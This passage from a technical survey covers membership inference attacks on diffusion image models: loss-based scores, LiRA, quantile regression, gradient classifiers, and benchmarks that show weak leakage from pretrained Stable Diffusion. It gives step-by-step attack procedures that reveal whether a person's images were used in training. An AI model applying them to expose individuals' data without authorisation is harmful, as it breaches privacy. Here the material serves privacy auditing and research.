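The filter helped most on fine-tuned models and had little effect on Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning. On a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 2,500 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO collection, it raised the plain loss's AUC from 0.879 to 0.983 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 4.8% to 42.0%. With half as many fine-tuning steps, the AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.754, but the TPR rose only from 1.6% to 5.4%.

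Lian and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the filter, but their experiments are the better reason to use it. The argument assumes that members' and non-members' scores have the same mean and differ only in spread, which is odd because the error is supposed to be lower on members.

### Searching for the training noise

In *OMS* (2025), Fu, Wang and colleagues (a different team from PFAMI's) point out that an attacker cannot reproduce the random noise used in training, and propose searching for it. The attacker mixes some starting noise ε_0 into the image and reads the network's prediction, ε_1. The attacker then mixes ε_1 into the original image in place of ε_0 and reads ε_2. Repeating this step is called fixed-point iteration, because the noise stops changing once the network predicts the same noise that was mixed in.

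The plain loss compares ε_0 with ε_1, while OMS ("One More Step") compares ε_0 with ε_2, which takes one more query. On CIFAR-10, OMS raised the plain loss's AUC from 0.783 to 0.857, and a third step raised it to 0.871. Combining OMS with PIA raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 28.9% to 60.1%.

The gains are large, but the attack probably doesn't recover the training noise, because training pairs each member with thousands of noises rather than one. *OMS* also reports that each step of the iteration brings different starting points closer together. An iteration that does this everywhere has only one fixed point, which depends on the image and the timestep but not on the starting noise. It seems more likely that the second prediction gives the attacker another measurement of how the network responds to the image.

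The same tests show that the rankings of the older scores depend on the target. On web photographs of faces, SecMI's AUC was 0.649, well below the plain loss's 0.795, although SecMI did better on the other three datasets. On U-ViT, a diffusion model that uses a transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, PIA's AUC was 0.529, close to guessing, while PIAN reached 0.611, the plain loss 0.637 and SecMI 0.744. An auditor who tries only one of these scores could easily miss leakage that another would detect.

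### Agreement among several predictions

In *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, Li, Chen and Fan (2025) compare five predictions instead of the two neighbouring ones used in SecMI. They add noise to the candidate once, denoise it with DDIM from t = 80 in jumps of ten timesteps, and keep the noise predicted at each stop. The score is based on the average distance between these predictions, which should be smaller for members.

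Li and colleagues also add much less noise than the model was trained on, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. At t = 80 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this reduces the noise's effective weight from about 0.26 to 0.026, roughly the normal weight at t = 5. The attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957 with the weaker noise, compared with 0.806 at full strength. Li and colleagues suggest that the weaker noise preserves the image's structure, so the network can still recognise a member.

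At 1% FPR the attack identified 28.7% of CIFAR-10 members, about three times SecMI's 9.1%. The improvement was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet (14.6% against 12.7%) and almost absent on CIFAR-100 (9.7% against 9.3%). The SecMI figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are identical to those published in 2023, so Li and colleagues probably copied them instead of running SecMI on their own models. If so, some of the difference between the attacks could come from differences between the models. The attack was also considerably weaker on Stable Diffusion.

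### Formulas, queries and access

All of these scores need grey-box access, which commercial image services rarely allow. Kong and colleagues suggest that future services might allow it, because some methods for filling in missing parts of an image use the same intermediate outputs. For now, the scores are mainly useful to developers who audit their own models and people who download published ones.

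In the table, ε_θ(x, t; ε) stands for the network's prediction after the attacker mixes noise ε into image x at timestep t.

| Score | Formula | Queries per image | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | ‖ε − ε_θ(x, t; ε)‖², with random ε | 1 per draw | Grey-box |
| SecMI | c²·‖e_t − e_{t+1}‖², with predictions from neighbouring timesteps | 12 | Grey-box |
| PIA | ‖ε_0 − ε_θ(x, t; ε_0)‖, with ε_0 = ε_θ(x, 0) | 2 | Grey-box |
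| PFAMI | Mean of (L(x̃_j) − L(x)) / L(x) over altered copies | (M + 1)·N, or 20 in the basic version | Grey-box, plus data to train a reference model |
| Frequency filter | ‖F(predicted image) − F(target image)‖, where F shrinks high frequencies | Same as the score it modifies | Grey-box |
| OMS | ‖ε_0 − ε_2‖, with ε_n = ε_θ(x, t; ε_{n−1}) | 1 more than the score it modifies | Grey-box |
| Noise aggregation | −log(mean distance between predictions + a small constant) | 5 | Grey-box |

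## From a score to a decision: thresholds, shadow models and classifiers

To decide whether a record is a member, an attacker needs a rule that turns the attack score into a yes or a no. The rule can matter more than the score. At a 1% false positive rate on similar CIFAR-10 models, the denoising loss identified 7.4% of members with Joseph and Hoshen's single threshold and 71% with Nasr and colleagues' shadow models. The stronger rules need more labelled records, more computing, or more knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

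### Ranking and a single threshold

The least demanding rule is the top-n ranking of the 2017 GAN attack, which needs no threshold but does need a pool of candidates that contains the whole training set. The result for each photograph also depends on which others are in the pool, so someone with only one photograph cannot use the rule.

With a fixed threshold, the attacker classifies each record separately. To set the threshold for a chosen FPR, the attacker needs known non-members from the same distribution as the candidates, but no known members. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 of these non-members and wants an FPR of 1%. The attacker computes their denoising losses, sorts them, and sets the threshold τ at the tenth lowest. Ten of the 1,000 non-members then have losses at or below τ and are wrongly classified as members, which gives an FPR of 1%.

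The FPR on new records will differ from 1% because the threshold varies from sample to sample. With 1,000 non-members, the threshold is the tenth-lowest loss, and the FPR on new records will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With only 100, the threshold is the lowest loss, and the FPR has about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 3%. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% takes ten times as many non-members for the same relative precision.

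*Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly calibrates its threshold on a held-out validation set. Attackers who instead want the threshold with the best overall accuracy also need known members, because accuracy depends on both false positives and false negatives.

Most published results assume more knowledge than either procedure requires. Researchers usually read the TPR at 1% FPR off the ROC curve of the test records, so the labels of those records determine the threshold. A developer auditing its own model has these labels, but an outsider does not. An outsider could look for images that the developer cannot have used, such as photographs taken after training ended, although these may differ from the training data in other ways. It could also train shadow models on records it knows and use them to choose a threshold.

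### Easy and hard images

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold fails when some images are easy for every model. An image's spread is the standard deviation of its loss across models that differ only in their starting weights and the random half of the data used to train them.

| Image | Mean loss with it in training | Mean loss without it | Spread | Loss under the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.0201 |
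| Hard | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.061 |

Each observed loss is close to what a model trained on that image would give and far below what a model not trained on it would give. But no single threshold works for both images. A threshold of 0.021 is nearly ideal for the easy image, flagging it 98% of the time when it is a member and 2% of the time when it is not, but it never flags the hard image. Raising the threshold to 0.065 would flag the hard image 95% of the time when it is a member, but would also flag the easy image every time, member or not. An attacker who wants few false positives therefore has to use the low threshold and miss hard images.

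The remedy is to ask which of the two explanations fits an image's loss better. If both groups of losses follow bell curves with means μ_in and μ_out and the same spread σ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an observed loss ℓ is

log ratio = ((ℓ − μ_out)² − (ℓ − μ_in)²) / (2σ²)

For the easy image this is (0.0019² − 0.0001²)/(2 × 0.0005²) = 7.2, and for the hard image it is (0.014² − 0.001²)/(2 × 0.003²) ≈ 10.8. The easy image's loss is therefore about 1,300 times as likely if the image was a member as if it was not, and the hard image's loss is about 50,000 times as likely. The hard image gives stronger evidence of membership, even though its loss is three times as high.

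These ratios also make it easy to account for how rare members are. If 1% of candidates are members, the odds before looking at the loss are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by each image's ratio gives a 93% probability of membership for the easy image and 99.8% for the hard one.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that some pictures are easier to fit than others. Including a picture in training also changes its loss much more for some pictures than for others.

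### LiRA step by step

The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, estimates the numbers in the table by training models. For a diffusion model it works like this:

1. The attacker collects data like the target's training set, including the candidate image, and trains shadow models on random halves of it. The candidate ends up in the training set of about half of them.
2. The attacker computes the candidate's denoising loss under every shadow model, always at the same timestep.
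3. The attacker separates the losses of shadow models that trained on the candidate (the IN losses) from the rest (the OUT losses) and fits a bell curve to each group.
4. The attacker computes the candidate's loss under the target model and divides its density under the IN curve by its density under the OUT curve.
5. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker answers "member".

With a threshold of 1, the attacker picks the more likely explanation, and a higher threshold gives fewer false positives. The attacker still uses one threshold for all images, but the ratio already accounts for each image's difficulty.

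Carlini and colleagues based the attack on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics. By this lemma, the test that thresholds the likelihood ratio has the highest TPR of all tests with a given FPR. In principle, the ratio should compare the probability of getting the trained model's weights with the candidate in the training data to the probability without it. Nobody can compute that ratio, so Carlini and colleagues compared the probabilities of the model's loss on the candidate instead. If the bell curves are accurate, this gives the best test based on that loss alone, but attacks that use more information could do better.

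Accurate curves need many shadow models. With 16, each curve is fitted to about eight losses, and a spread estimated from eight values is typically off by a quarter or more. The log ratio is sensitive to such errors. If the hard image's true spread were 0.004 instead of 0.003, its log ratio would be 6.1, and the ratio would fall from about 50,000 to about 440.

One common fix is to estimate a single spread for all images, which is more stable when shadow models are few. But a shared spread can be badly wrong for individual images. Applying the hard image's spread of 0.003 to the easy image would reduce its log ratio from 7.2 to 0.2, which is no evidence at all. (Taking the logarithm of each loss first would help, because the two spreads are then more alike, at roughly 2% and 4% of the mean.)

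An "offline" version of the attack takes less compute and uses only shadow models that did not train on the candidate. The attacker estimates the probability that such a model would give the candidate a loss as low as the target model's, and answers "member" if that probability is below the chosen FPR. The attacker can train these shadow models once and reuse them for any new candidate, whereas the full attack needs models trained on each candidate.

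The offline version can flag an image on weak evidence if training on that image barely changes its loss. This would happen if the training data also contained an identical copy. For example, an image might have a mean loss of 0.0200 when it is in the training set (IN) and 0.0201 when it is not (OUT), with a standard deviation of 0.0005 in both cases. A loss of 0.0189 is 2.4 standard deviations below the OUT mean, so the offline attack flags the image at 1% FPR. But that loss is also 2.2 standard deviations below the IN mean, so the full log ratio is only 0.46, which hardly favours membership.

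### LiRA on diffusion models

Nasr and colleagues report a TPR of 71% at 1% FPR on diffusion models, compared with less than 20% for the best image classifiers trained on the same data. They suggest that part of the difference may arise because diffusion models are usually trained for much longer.

Averaging over noise draws and mirror images raised the attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 7% to 44%. Averaging can have a large effect because it reduces the spread σ of the losses. For a loss exactly at the IN mean, the log ratio is (μ_out − μ_in)²/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples it. In the worked example, the easy image has a log ratio of 8 at its IN mean. If using a single noise draw doubled its spread to 0.001, the log ratio would fall to 2, and the odds of membership for even a typical member would be only about seven times the prior odds.

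Averaging cannot remove the whole spread. Some of it comes from differences between training runs, and more noise draws do nothing about those.

Shadow models take a long time to train. Tang and colleagues needed about two days on one graphics card to train a diffusion model on 32 × 32 pixel images. At that rate, sixteen models would take about a month, and the 256 that researchers often use for classifiers would take about 17 months. Joseph and Hoshen call LiRA computationally prohibitive for diffusion models and note that simple threshold attacks have become the standard.

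An attacker with only one shadow model can still make a rough correction for each image's difficulty. In a different experiment, Nasr and colleagues hid half of an image, had the target fill it in 5,000 times, and looked for the completions most like the original. They scored each completion by dividing its loss under the target by its loss under a model that had not trained on the image. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.0201/0.022 ≈ 0.91 for the easy image and 0.061/0.075 ≈ 0.81 for the hard one, while non-members would average about 1. The ratio puts the two images on the same scale, but a single shadow model gives no estimate of how much an image's loss varies between models.

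### The same attack on GANs

LiRA works with any score, so Nasr and colleagues used it to compare the discriminator's loss on three kinds of GAN (BigGAN, MHGAN and StyleGAN) with the denoising loss on diffusion models. At 0.1% FPR, the attack identified under 30% of members for the GANs and about 50% for the diffusion models.

This is the closest available to a like-for-like comparison of the two scores, because the data, the random halves and the decision rule are the same. Two of the remaining differences favour the attack on GANs. It used 256 models per architecture to estimate its curves, whereas the main diffusion experiments used 16, and it also used the target's own discriminator.

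Using the discriminator's loss instead of its logit may also have hurt the results, because the logit might have fitted LiRA's bell curves better.

The largest uncertainty is the effect of training. Nasr and colleagues used default settings for most of the GANs, trained BigGAN for longer to improve its images, and did not match the amount of training between GANs and diffusion models. The result shows that diffusion models leaked more when trained in the typical way, but not that they are less private by design.

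They also generated about a million images from each of seven published models and counted near-copies of CIFAR-10 training images, a test that needs neither the discriminator nor the loss. OpenAI's diffusion model produced 301, and StyleGAN-ADA, the GAN with the best images, produced 150. Both models had a Fréchet inception distance of 2.9, so image quality does not explain the gap. The other four GANs produced between 49 and 95, and the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues produced 232.

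Nasr and colleagues found 1,280 copied images with their own diffusion models and 361 with a StyleGAN, and 244 images were in both groups. If each kind of model had memorised images at random, the groups would have shared about ten. So some images seem to be easy to memorise for reasons that have little to do with the architecture.

### How LiRA has held up

LiRA has been the standard of comparison since 2021, but most evaluations tested it under favourable conditions. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (March 2026), Jebreel and Sánchez tested it on models trained to avoid overfitting, with thresholds taken from shadow models instead of the target's own labelled data. They trained 256 models for each setting and used each in turn as the target. Each target's threshold was the median of the thresholds that would have been right for the other 255.

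The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for the full version of LiRA. The loss ratio is test loss divided by training loss. The precision values are for a candidate pool with 1% members and a target FPR of 0.001%.

| Classifier | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 71.0 | 10.3% | 94.7% |
| More augmentation and regularisation | 1.88 | 2.7% | 66.5% |
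| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 1.36 | 0.5% | 49.1% |

The better-trained classifiers were also more accurate on test images, so their developers did not sacrifice accuracy for the added privacy. Part of the loss of precision comes from using thresholds that were not set on the target's own data. For the second classifier, the intended FPR was 0.001%, but the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. When the thresholds were set on the target's own data, the measured FPR was zero and the precision was a misleading 100%.

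Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds and compared which images LiRA marked as vulnerable at 0.001% FPR. Two runs agreed on about half of the images that either had marked. Only 367 of the 4,833 images marked in any run were marked in all 12. The overall ranking of images by vulnerability was much more stable, with an average correlation of 83.5% between runs. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at identifying a small, definite set of exposed ones. The variation between runs does not make a particular released model safe, because its weights and any information they leak are fixed.

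The experiments tested only classifiers: ResNet-18, WideResNet, EfficientNet-V2 and a plain fully connected network, on small photographs, traffic signs and shopping records. The difficulty of borrowing a threshold should also apply to generative models, since nothing about it is specific to classifiers.

Their proposed warning sign, the loss ratio, probably does not apply unchanged to diffusion models, which could have a low ratio and still leak. They found that classifiers with ratios below 2 were much harder to attack. But the two images in the worked example have ratios of only 1.10 and 1.25, and LiRA identifies both with confidence because the gaps are large relative to the spread.

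### Quantile regression

An attacker can also predict how hard an image is from the image itself, without training any shadow models. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression*, train a small neural network on known non-members to output a separate threshold for each image. The score is SecMI's t-error, and the procedure has three steps:

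1. Compute the t-error of every known non-member under the target model.
2. Train the network to take an image and predict the α-quantile of its t-error, the value that a non-member of that kind would fall below with probability α.
3. Answer "member" if a candidate's t-error is at or below the network's prediction for it.

For an FPR of 1%, α is 0.01. If the network learned the worked example's OUT curves exactly, it would set the thresholds 2.33 standard deviations below the OUT means, at 0.0208 for the easy image and 0.068 for the hard one. The observed losses of 0.0201 and 0.061 are below these thresholds, so the attack would identify both members.

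The network learns a quantile instead of an average because it trains on the pinball loss. For a predicted threshold q and an observed t-error ℓ, this is

(1 − α)·(q − ℓ) if ℓ ≤ q, and α·(ℓ − q) if ℓ > q

With α = 0.01, the loss is 0.99 for each unit the threshold is too high and 0.01 for each unit it is too low. The total loss is smallest when 1% of non-member scores lie below the threshold. This loss is awkward to minimise because its slope takes only two values, however far off the prediction is. Tang and colleagues address this by training several networks on resampled versions of the data and taking a majority vote.

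Quantile regression resembles offline LiRA, but LiRA estimates how one image's loss varies between models, while the regression network estimates how the scores of similar-looking images vary under a single model. If the network rates two images as equally difficult, it gives them the same threshold, even if one is harder. The 1% FPR is also an average over non-members, so some kinds of image may have a much higher rate. The advantage of quantile regression is that the attacker doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the target. Tang and colleagues estimate that training eight regression networks takes 32 minutes, compared with 12 days for six shadow diffusion models.

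They report that the attack, using seven networks of only 5,666 weights each, identified 99.94% of CIFAR-10 members at 1% FPR and 99.86% at 0.1%. A single threshold on the same scores identified 9.6% and 0.7% at the same rates. The attack did just as well on CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The CIFAR-10 target was the model released with SecMI, on which attacks with much more information do far worse. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still present TPRs of around 30% at 1% FPR as good results on similar models. CIFAR-10 also contains many near-duplicates, and Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 of its 50,000 images in a deduplication test. A rule that depends only on an image and its score should often confuse a member with its near-copy among the non-members, yet a TPR of 99.86% leaves only 35 of 25,000 members undetected. Setting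 a threshold for each image is sound in principle, but these numbers need independent replication.

A later variant, *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), predicts a mean and a spread for each record's score instead of a fixed quantile, then computes where the observed score falls on the bell curve they define. This gives one calibrated number per record, so an auditor can choose the FPR afterwards without training another network.

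### A classifier on SecMI's error map

The rules so far base each decision on one number per record, but a trained classifier can use more of the model's response. SecMI's t-error, for example, sums the squared differences over all the pixels of an image, which discards where the differences are. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* also describes a second version of the attack that keeps the absolute difference at every pixel and passes the resulting map to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The classifier outputs a confidence that the map belongs to a member, and the attacker thresholds that confidence.

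| Collection | TPR at 1% FPR, plain threshold | TPR at 1% FPR, classifier | TPR at 0.1% FPR, plain threshold | TPR at 0.1% FPR, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.11% | 37.98% | 0.66% | 7.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.26% | 30.17% | 0.46% | 5.09% |
| STL10-U | 10.87% | 26.66% | 0.73% | 3.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.67% | 29.77% | 0.69% | 3.50% |

The classifier helps most when few false positives can be tolerated. On CIFAR-10 it caught about four times as many members at 1% FPR and more than 11 times as many at 0.1%, although the AUC rose only from 0.881 to 0.951. The map probably lets the classifier judge how difficult an image is, because errors along edges and in texture show how much detail the image has. It could then treat the same total error as evidence of membership for a detailed image but not for a plain one.

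Training the classifier requires sensitive data, because each image must be labelled as a member or non-member of the target's training set. The researchers used 20% of the members and 20% of the non-members, which for CIFAR-10 means 5,000 of each. An artist who wants to know whether the target was trained on one drawing does not have these labels, though a developer does. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the plain threshold is slightly uneven because they tested the classifier only on the remaining images.

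A classifier of this size can overfit in two ways. It can memorise the 10,000 maps it trained on, which testing on other images would reveal. It can also learn incidental differences between members and non-members, such as subject or image compression, which testing on more images from the same two groups would not reveal. The random split rules out the second problem in these experiments, but it is a real risk when members and non-members come from different collections. In later tests of large models, some trained classifiers failed on fresh data.

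### Gradients as features

In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the gradient of the denoising loss, which describes how training would adjust each of the model's weights to lower the loss on a given record. They call the attack GSA, for gradient attack based on subsampling and aggregation. They expect smaller gradients on members because a model that has already fitted a record needs little further adjustment.

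The gradient holds information that the loss lacks. Writing the loss as ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

2·(ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)ᵀ · ∇_θ ε_θ(x_t, t)

The first factor is the error, which also determines the loss. The second measures how strongly each weight affects the prediction for this image, so two images with the same loss can have quite different gradients.

A full gradient is far too large to use directly. The diffusion model that Pang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 114 million weights, and a classifier with 114 million inputs and a few thousand examples would simply memorise them. GSA reduces the gradient to one number per layer:

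1. Choose ten equally spaced timesteps, add noise to the record at each one, and compute the denoising losses.
2. Compute the gradient and take its squared length within each layer of the network.
3. Do this for the known members and non-members of several shadow models, and train an ordinary classifier on the results.
4. Compute the same numbers for the candidate under the target model, and let the classifier decide.

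The attack has two versions. GSA₁ averages the ten losses and then computes one gradient, while GSA₂ computes a gradient at each timestep and averages the per-layer values. On the largest model tested, GSA₁ took under two hours and GSA₂ took nearly six.

Pang and colleagues used six shadow models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two for Imagen, a text-to-image model. They trained Imagen from scratch on captioned MS-COCO photographs, using an open-source version of Google's design. They also trained a classifier on the losses from the same ten timesteps to isolate what the gradients add. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, with the TPR at 0.1% FPR in brackets.

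| Features | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MS-COCO (Imagen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 14.6% (2.1%) | 3.4% (0.4%) | 7.3% (1.1%) |
| Gradients, GSA₁ | 99.7% (82.9%) | 99.5% (93.7%) | 95.4% (62.7%) |
| Gradients, GSA₂ | 97.9% (58.6%) | 96.4% (74.3%) | 99.8% (97.6%) |

The difference between the first row and the others is the best evidence that gradients reveal much more than losses. Pang and colleagues also report that LiRA, with as many shadow models and as much training, identified only 1.45% of CIFAR-10 members at 1% FPR. This comparison is less informative because six shadow models leave only about three losses for each of LiRA's curves. It shows that GSA works better than LiRA with few shadow models, but not how the two would compare with many.

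The targets were also easy ones. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models each trained on 8,000 images for 400 passes, and the Imagen model made about 1,280 passes through 30,000 images. The CIFAR-10 result comes from a model trained without random flips, which are a default in most diffusion training. When Pang and colleagues added flips, the attack success rate of GSA₁ fell from 0.993 to 0.793. (The loss-based classifier fell to 0.524, close to guessing.)

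Unlike SecMI's classifier, GSA's is trained on labels from shadow models, so the attacker needs no known members of the target. But the classifier can overfit to the shadow models' gradients, whose sizes depend on how long the models have trained. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack worked best when the shadow models had trained for about as long as the target, and training them for longer could make it worse. With Imagen, the target's over-training mattered more than a close match in training length. Using shadow models trained for 200,000 steps, GSA₂ had a success rate of 84.9% against a target trained for 400,000 steps and 60.7% against one trained for 200,000.

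For an open model, training shadow models is harder than getting white-box access. The attacker has to train several models from scratch, with a design, data and number of passes similar to the target's. This is feasible when the target was trained on 8,000 small pictures, but almost no attacker could do it for Stable Diffusion.

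## Tests on large pretrained models (2023–2026)

Most of the diffusion models in the experiments so far were trained on tens of thousands of images, each used hundreds or thousands of times. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 600 million images for one or two passes, though *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* gives a lower figure of 160 million images. The first tests suggested that it still leaks membership. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* reports that SecMI infers membership precisely in every setting, including Stable Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion, SecMI had an AUC of 0.701 and a TPR of 18.6% at 1% FPR. PIA did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.739 and a TPR of 19.8%.

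Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, point out that both tests took their members from LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, but their non-members from MS-COCO. They trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the two groups apart without running Stable Diffusion. On new images, it flagged 90.0% of the LAION images and 11.6% of the COCO images as members. An AUC of 0.70 on such a test is therefore no evidence of leakage, because a score can reach it by detecting which collection an image came from.

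The SecMI paper criticises another study for drawing members and non-members from different distributions, and sets out to draw both from the same one. Its CIFAR-10 tests do this with a random split, but Stable Diffusion's training data has no such split.

### A matched set for Stable Diffusion

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, built a set of non-members that resemble the members. Their method has three steps:

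1. Take candidates from the part of LAION whose captions were not originally in English. LAION had machine-translated these captions, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained only on the images with English captions. Keep only images with a predicted aesthetic score above 5, as in the last stages of Stable Diffusion's training.
2. Remove copies of members. For each of 160,000 candidates, retrieve up to 40 similar images from LAION, and discard the candidate if an image with an English caption is too close to it.
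3. Make the members resemble the remaining non-members. Train a classifier to tell their captions apart, keep only members that it mistakes for non-members, and repeat.

The second step removed about three-quarters of the candidates and left 42,500. Dubiński and colleagues checked 300 of these by hand and found no copies, so probably fewer than 1% of the remaining candidates are copies. The third step was necessary because a simple classifier could recognise translated captions with 90% accuracy. After three rounds, they had 40,000 members, and a new classifier did little better than guessing.

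This dataset, called LAION-mi, matches members and non-members closely but not perfectly. On a measure like the Fréchet inception distance, the gap between the two groups' captions fell from 66.4 to 13.5, while two random halves of one group are about 9.8 apart. Some images may also be wrongly labelled as members. LAION lists web addresses instead of storing images, and about 10% of the links were dead, so Stable Diffusion's developers may never have downloaded some of the images.

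On LAION-mi, the plain denoising loss at t = 100, averaged over five noise draws, identified 1.92% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The best of several new attacks identified 2.51%. An attack that compared the candidate image with one generated from its caption alone identified 0.35%, below the 1% expected from random guessing.

Dubiński and colleagues ran the same attacks on a copy of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 633 captioned Pokémon pictures. The plain loss attack identified 80.9% of members at 1% FPR, and the best attack identified 99.5%. Many earlier studies had tested attacks on fine-tuned models because their non-members are known. Such tests measure leakage from the fine-tuning set and greatly overstate leakage from pretraining.

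### The CopyMark benchmark

Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, compares five attacks in five set-ups. The first two set-ups in the table repeat older tests, and the other three are new.

| Target model | Members | Non-members | Training images | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | CelebA-HQ faces | FFHQ faces | 50,000 | 500 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | MS-COCO | 600 million | 1 |
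| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | LAION, translated captions | 600 million | 1 |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog | MS-COCO | 2.5 million | 1 |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru comics | HakuBooru comics, held out | 5.2 million | 1 |

For each set-up, Liang and You drew 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members as validation data, which they used to choose thresholds and train classifiers. They then tested the thresholds and classifiers on a second draw of the same size.

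The next table gives the validation AUC of three attacks that threshold a score, with the TPR at 1% FPR in brackets.

| Set-up | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, faces | 0.613 (7.3%) | 0.625 (2.3%) | 0.917 (49.9%) |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION and COCO | 0.699 (28.9%) | 0.762 (31.2%) | 0.587 (21.2%) |
| Stable Diffusion, matched LAION | 0.523 (1.3%) | 0.535 (1.3%) | 0.510 (1.6%) |
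| CommonCanvas-XL | 0.500 (0.9%) | 0.518 (1.2%) | 0.503 (1.2%) |
| Kohaku-XL | 0.501 (1.2%) | 0.505 (0.8%) | 0.498 (1.0%) |

The second and third rows use the same model, so the drop between them comes from the choice of images. With matched images, SecMI identified 32 of 2,500 members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 25 of 2,500 non-members, and a difference of seven images could easily be due to chance.

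The other two attacks are versions of GSA, which trains a classifier on gradients. In CopyMark, the classifier learned from the target's own members and non-members in the validation data. Both versions were perfect on that data in all five set-ups. Each cell in the table below gives the TPR, then the FPR, on the test data, with thresholds meant to give an FPR of 1%. The last column is the image classifier that never uses the target model.

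| Set-up | GSA₁ | GSA₂ | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, faces | 95.2%, 1.2% | 94.9%, 1.3% | 99.3%, 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION and COCO | 85.9%, 9.7% | 85.6%, 8.4% | 90.0%, 11.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, matched LAION | 70.2%, 27.0% | 66.8%, 27.4% | 45.9%, 39.4% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | 89.1%, 31.3% | 88.8%, 10.5% | 88.0%, 15.6% |
| Kohaku-XL | 56.7%, 41.9% | 55.4%, 42.9% | 42.0%, 30.6% |

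On matched LAION images, the gradient classifiers wrongly flagged about 27% of non-members when their thresholds were meant to flag 1%, and 41% to 42% when the thresholds were meant to flag 0.1%. A stricter threshold cannot make the same classifier flag more images, so these figures must come from separately trained classifiers or contain an error. Liang and You conclude that the gradient attacks are not trustworthy evidence either.

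Still, the matched LAION row suggests that gradients contain some information about membership even after a single pass. GSA₁ flagged members 43 percentage points more often than non-members, compared with under 7 points for the image classifier. This isn't conclusive, because the image classifier didn't use the captions, and the translated captions may still differ slightly.

The last two rows are weaker evidence. The image classifier separated CommonCatalog from COCO about as well as the gradient attacks did, although Liang and You call the difference between the two datasets minor. The Kohaku-XL split is supposed to be random, which should leave the classifier nothing to detect, but it flagged members 11 points more often than non-members. The two groups of comics must therefore differ, and that could explain most of GSA's 15-point difference.

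### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an artist thinks it equally likely that Stable Diffusion did or did not train on one of her drawings, and SecMI flags it at the threshold for 1% FPR. With the rates for matched LAION images, the probability of membership is now

0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.01) ≈ 56%

so the flag has moved it by six points. At the 9.1% TPR that SecMI reached on an over-trained CIFAR-10 model, the same flag would have raised the probability to 90%. A flag from GSA₁, at its test rates, would raise it to 72%, which is better but far from proof. If the artist had started from a probability of 1%, SecMI's flag would raise it to 1.3%.

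Newer tests on LAION-mi give similar results. Qi, Wang and colleagues (May 2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, attacked three versions of Stable Diffusion from 1.2 to 1.5. AUCs ranged from 0.516 to 0.538 for the plain loss, from 0.517 to 0.555 for SecMI, and from 0.482 to 0.527 for PIA. Scores that vary the caption do better, and the one Qi, Wang and colleagues introduced reached about 0.66. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, also report gains on pretrained models from a caption-based score.

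To test Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qi and colleagues built a new dataset. They took members from LAION and non-members from photographs released on Flickr after 1 January 2025, then filtered both groups to make them alike. SecMI's AUC on this set was 0.347. A model that leaked nothing would give about 0.5 on matched data, so an AUC this low suggests that the newer photographs are easier to denoise. Any result on this set, including a high AUC, is therefore hard to interpret.

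### Why the scores fail

Liang and You give two reasons why denoising loss is a weak attack score on pretrained models. A pretrained model makes only one or two passes over its data, so training lowers the loss on each member very little. The loss also depends on the random noise, and it may vary more between noise draws than between members and non-members.

If members' and non-members' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, SecMI's AUC of 0.881 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between their means. On matched LAION images, its AUC of 0.523 corresponds to a gap of 0.08 standard deviations.

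The small number of training passes is the better supported explanation. The same network leaked heavily after fine-tuning on 633 images, and leakage rose with the number of passes in the experiments on small models.

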